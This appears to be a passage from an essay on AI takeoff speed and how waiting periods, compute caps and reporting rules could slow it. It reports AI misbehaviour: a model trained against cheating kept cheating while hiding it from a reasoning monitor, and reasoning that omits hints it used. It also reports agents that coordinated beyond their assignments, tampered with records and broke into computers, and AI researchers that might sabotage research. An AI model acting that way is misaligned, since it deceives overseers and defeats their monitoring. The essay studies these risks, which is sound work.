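These benefits depend on the services staying separate. OpenAI's agents had separate assignments but coordinated anyway. Companies also tend to build many services from the same general model, so a fault in that model affects all of them, and two services may agree because they make the same mistake. Gwern Branwen anticipated part of this difficulty in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that customers will prefer systems that choose their own actions because they will outperform those that wait for instructions.

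Some faults arise from the way services interact. On May 6, 2010, automated trading contributed to a sudden plunge in American share prices, most of which reversed within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of how a large automated sale had interacted with the reactions of other traders. A research system made of thousands of services could fail in a similar way even if every service passed its own tests. Dividing the work should still make ordinary faults quicker to fix, but it gives no reason to expect a slower takeoff.

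### Agents whose plans people can read

If customers insist on agents, choosing ones that think in words may keep some of the same advantage. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made this case in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A language agent is a program built around a language model that stores its goals, memories and plans as ordinary sentences. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park and colleagues had put 25 of them in a simulated village. They gave one the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and the agents spread the invitations and arranged to attend. Anyone could read the records to learn why a particular agent had come.

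Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with agents that learn their goals from rewards. In a well-known example, a system trained to score points in a boat-racing game learned to circle through the same targets instead of finishing the race. The developers of a language agent can write down that it should finish, and the language model can already interpret that instruction fairly well. They can read the plan before the agent carries it out. If the goal is wrong, they can edit a sentence in minutes, whereas retraining might take months.

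This would make correction much faster without slowing takeoff. Written plans might even speed up research slightly, since agents can share and revise them in seconds.

But the argument assumes that the text controls what the agent does, and that has become less certain since 2023. Today's reasoning models still reason mostly in text, but reinforcement learning shapes how they write it, which brings back the problem of learned goals. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether such text is complete by adding hints to questions and examining cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

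A model's written reasoning can be very useful for monitoring even when it is incomplete. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), found that an automated monitor caught 95 percent of certain kinds of cheating when it could read a model's reasoning, compared with 60 percent when it saw only the model's actions. They then penalised the model for reasoning about cheating. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

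So developers can destroy readability by trying to use it as a quick fix. They could also lose it by making models more efficient, since words are a slow way for a model to pass information to itself. Researchers at Meta showed in 2024 that a model can do some of its reasoning in strings of numbers that it never turns into text. Agents may also interfere with the record, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in 2026. A language agent takes less time to correct as long as its words honestly reflect its reasoning and somebody reads them, but ordinary changes in training can remove this advantage even if nobody chooses a different architecture.

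## Can people slow a takeoff without changing the research path?

Companies have spent so much on language models that few would switch to another research path just because its takeoff might be slower. But they might be able to slow the takeoff on their current path. The two proposals are to build general AI early, while computing hardware is scarce, and to restrain developers once their models start to speed up research.

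### Building sooner, while chips are scarce

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. He expected the two to go together because, if AGI came soon, developers would find it easier to coordinate and a new system would have less of a hardware overhang to exploit.

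Two people outside OpenAI gave the best argument they could find for this in a forum post later that year, though neither fully accepted it. They agreed that a late AGI followed by an equally slow takeoff would be safer still. But they thought waiting would make a slow takeoff less likely, because cheap chips would accumulate, more companies would learn to build advanced AI, and the few fairly cautious Western laboratories that were ahead might lose their lead. On this view, a leading company should use all the hardware it can get now, even if that brings AGI closer.

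The argument depends on hardware improving at the same rate whatever happens in AI. That was roughly true for decades, when video games and ordinary business computing paid for most of the progress in chips, but it stopped being true soon after Altman wrote. OpenAI's compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year since late 2022, or about 50-fold in three years. If its budget had stayed the same and the price of computing had halved every two years, its compute would have grown about 2.8-fold in three years, so most of the growth must have come from extra spending.

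The argument also assumes that building AI early doesn't attract investment. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, when the sums are large and the returns uncertain, investors are likely to pay for some compute, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide whether to pay for more. Each successful model therefore helps pay for the next data centre. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are now investing more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program did combined. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record.

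Rushing AI development helped end the compute shortage that was supposed to make rushing safe. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI of that ability needed about as much compute to run as today's models.

Someone who still favours building early could reply that companies have at least used hardware as it arrived, so each generation of models has been a modest step up from the last. This is a good argument that progress has been continuous, but continuous progress can still be very fast. An early AGI might also mean that general AI needs less compute than people thought. Companies could then afford far more compute than the first system needed, which would make takeoff faster.

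The record on coordination is mixed. Competition is close, as the argument predicted. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But Parrack (2026) reports in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk have all called for a slower pace. They did so after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, so visible danger seems to have helped coordination more than an early start did.

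The remaining premise, that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, has held up best. Researchers can learn much more from today's models than from those of 2023. But hurrying makes sense only if it lengthens takeoff enough to make up for the time lost beforehand. One rough guess in the discussion of the forum post was that pausing for six months would shorten takeoff by three. At that rate, a pause is worthwhile unless a month of takeoff is worth more than two months before it. A month of takeoff could easily be worth that much, but the guess assumed that hardware and algorithms matter about equally, and nobody has measured how much a pause would shorten takeoff.

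If the months near the end are the most valuable, people could also try to add some there directly.

### A waiting period for new models

A company that finishes a better model can use it almost immediately to develop the next one. A waiting period would forbid this for a fixed time, but the company could meanwhile still test, study and sell the model.

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a waiting period for models significantly more capable than earlier ones, in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The wait would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let models build their own successors, one after another, without any human understanding what the models are doing. He offers the waiting period as a way to set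 a limit before that point.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During that period after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. ABC News reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January. Amodei calls six weeks substantial, given how close the competition is.

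The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate what such measures would achieve. Lifland reports these median delays:

| Measure | Until AI can fully automate AI research | Until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it would apply to every small improvement in a model. The median estimate is that a six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers would keep working during the six weeks and have better methods to use when the training run starts.

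These estimates have wide ranges, and the group's model had recently badly underestimated Anthropic's pace. The general pattern is easier to believe than the exact numbers, because delaying one training run postpones only one step, while a waiting period applies every time a new model would otherwise join the research.

### How much a wait can slow the loop

Suppose the generation time is *T* days and the wait is *w* days. If no useful research happened during the wait, each turn of the loop would take *T* + *w* days, so the wait would slow the loop by a factor of

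(*T* + *w*) / *T*.

| Generation time | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.16 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 30 days | 1.47 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 days | 3 | 9.6 | 13.9 |

The top row is the closest to the present. At that speed, Anthropic's two-week wait makes each turn at most 16 percent longer.

The real effect is smaller because older models keep working. If the previous model does research at a fraction *q* of the new one's speed, then during the wait it does as much as the new model would have done in *qw* days. The turn then takes

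*T* + *w*(1 − *q*)

days, provided the older model doesn't finish the whole job before the wait ends. With *T* at 90 and *q* at 0.8, a 14-day wait adds only 2.8 days to each turn and a 90-day wait adds 18. If the older model is only half as fast, they add 7 and 45 days. The wait therefore has its greatest effect when a new model is much better than the last one, which is also when developers have most reason to test it before they rely on it.

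A 90-day wait would also hold the loop to about four turns a year, however fast the research became. Like a three-month training run, the wait would rule out a vertical asymptote but would not limit how much capability rises each turn.

A company might combine many small improvements into one large jump, and the resulting model would be harder to compare with anything people had already tested. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider, among other options, limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a limit would address the problem directly, but regulators would need a good measure of capability, and the existing benchmarks are getting too easy.

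In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a much longer wait, of perhaps nine months after a model's training ends, before companies could use it for AI research. They point out that this would also delay when the AI systems doing the research are capable of sabotaging it, or of training the next model to share their aims.

### Limits on research compute

Governments could instead limit how much compute companies use to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, independent auditors check the figures, and companies then shift compute to customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their colleagues expect a much shorter delay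 from a 90-day wait.

In one of Larsen and Dean's examples, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research. Capping that share at 15 percent would leave less than a quarter of the research compute. Once AI does all the research, both the AI researchers and their experiments run on this compute. If the pace of research is proportional to compute, the cap slows progress 4.3-fold. If doubling the compute makes research only 1.4 times as fast, the cap slows progress about 2.1-fold.

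A cap takes effect immediately but weakens as software improves. After two doublings of efficiency, the company in the example would have regained nearly all the AI labour it lost. A waiting period barely slows the loop while each turn takes three months, but it has more effect as the turns get shorter. The two limits work well together because the cap slows progress before automation is complete and the waiting period matters most afterwards.

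*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete will also grow half as fast. But its model assumes that software cannot set off an intelligence explosion without more compute, so it can't show how well a compute limit would work during such an explosion.

A bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on December 8, 2026 would impose a compute cap and a waiting period from April 2027. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it and say it might, quite optimistically, gain a year or so. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait.

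Their main objection is that neither limit covers models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Algorithms are improving so fast that a new model below this threshold can probably outperform a larger one that is several months old, so a company could do its research with small new models and avoid the wait. They also worry that companies could outsource research to start-ups, and that independent checks on the compute figures would not begin until October 2028. One of the group expects a superhuman AI researcher by about May 2027 and the others expect one later that year, so even a good law might come too late.

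The effect of a limit also depends on how it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting training compute leads to rapid progress later only if progress can catch up with where it would have been, and either the restriction ends suddenly or companies find a way around it. If companies went on building data centres for their customers during a cap, they would have plenty of hardware ready when it ended. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favours caps that rise at an adjustable rate, or taxes that governments can vary, partly because nobody can tell in advance exactly which months will matter most. Raising a cap gradually would also make a sudden jump less likely.

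### What outsiders would need to see

Companies use their best models internally before they release them, so a company could break a rule about internal research without customers noticing. The public also learns about the automation of AI research late and in pieces. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. No law required it to collect or publish that figure in a standard form.

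Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardised reports, to officials and outside auditors, on three subjects:

1. The likelihood of an intelligence explosion. Companies would report how they divide research spending between people, AI labour and experiments, and how much shortages of compute or data hold them back.
2. Whether one has begun. The reports would include the share of research contributions that AI makes and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient.
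3. Human oversight. Companies would explain how they decide to use a model more widely inside the company and how they supervise it, and would report incidents.

Reports alone would depend heavily on the companies' honesty. Chan and colleagues therefore also suggest having independent evaluators test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Governments could prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres and to check whether other countries are keeping an agreement.

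Amodei wants governments to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. That rule is closer to the real goal than a compute cap, but it is harder to check because someone has to judge whether the improvements are good enough. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to spend a minimum share of compute, for example 25 percent, on work whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. An auditor would not have to decide whether a project was really safety research, because a company would have little reason to publish discoveries that helped its competitors.

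### Rivals, costs and the case for stopping

The most common objection is that rivals won't slow down. Earlier in 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, and that Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk has since publicly supported slowing down, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits for the whole industry based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Statements like these make a joint slowdown more plausible, but making them is much easier than delaying a model.

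A country's lead roughly limits how long it can slow down alone. If American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and halve their pace while the Chinese continue as before, the lead lasts 18 months. If the Americans instead only adopt a 14-day wait, and it slows them by the maximum factor of 1.16, the lead lasts more than five years.

Even these figures may be too pessimistic. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Parrack adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company may have about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks could make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally good. The American company could slow down considerably without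 falling behind. This advantage depends on export controls that keep advanced chips scarce in China.

Parrack also doubts that racing is always faster. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If a steadier pace avoided some of these setbacks, it might slow overall progress only a little. One company's bad year is weak evidence for this, but it does show that people will overestimate the delay from a slowdown if they compare it with uninterrupted progress.

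Delay has other drawbacks. People who need new medicines would have to wait longer for them, which would do little harm if the delay lasted a few weeks but a lot if it lasted many years. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly written rules to slow every company except the one it favoured. That risk depends less on the length of the delay than on who enforces the rules. Anthropic's investors do not seem to have feared a six-week delay, since its shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though the rise may have had other causes.

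Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, makes the opposite objection. He assumes that Anthropic is six generations away from a model it can no longer control, and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that model by 84 days. He compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, who offers to slow to 85 when they should stop. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do the same.

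The 84 days are an overestimate if older models keep working, as Häggström recognises when he calls his assumptions optimistic. His conclusion follows if the precipice is real and close, and if stopping is possible. Amodei, by contrast, thinks that companies can build AI safely, that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states get there first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions, but doubts that Anthropic's safety standards are high enough to justify racing in order to spread them.

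Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan answers the worry about rivals better than a permanent halt by one company would. But it requires much more political agreement than a waiting period like Amodei's, which could start sooner. A short wait might help bring about a longer one by giving companies and auditors practice, as Lifland says of Anthropic's experiment.

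### When restraint can make up for a fast architecture

A waiting period works best on an architecture that is fast because its generation time is short. Suppose a fault takes six months to correct and a new model takes a week to build. Without a waiting period, the loop could run about 26 times before the fix is in use. If each improved model had to wait 90 days before helping to build another, the loop could run at most twice. Today's language models have a generation time of about three months, so the loop would run twice without a waiting period, and the same 90-day wait might reduce that to once.

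Keeping a new model out of research for 90 days works only if the wait applies to every developer near the frontier and starts before their models are too dangerous to keep. Developers also have to use the wait to test the new model, and be willing to extend it if they find something wrong. Waiting without testing slows the takeoff but doesn't correct anything.

Large language models are a fairly good target for such rules because they depend on so much hardware. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that companies get their compute through a very specific supply chain, which gives governments considerable leverage. A few companies run most of the largest data centres, and inspectors know where those data centres are.

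The brain-like algorithm that Byrnes fears would be much harder to regulate. He guesses that training it would take one five-hundredth of the operations needed for the California bill to apply. A ban on using new models for research would hardly slow the takeoff he describes either, since that takeoff does not depend on recursive self-improvement. If he is right about that path, people would have to restrain it before anyone found the algorithm.
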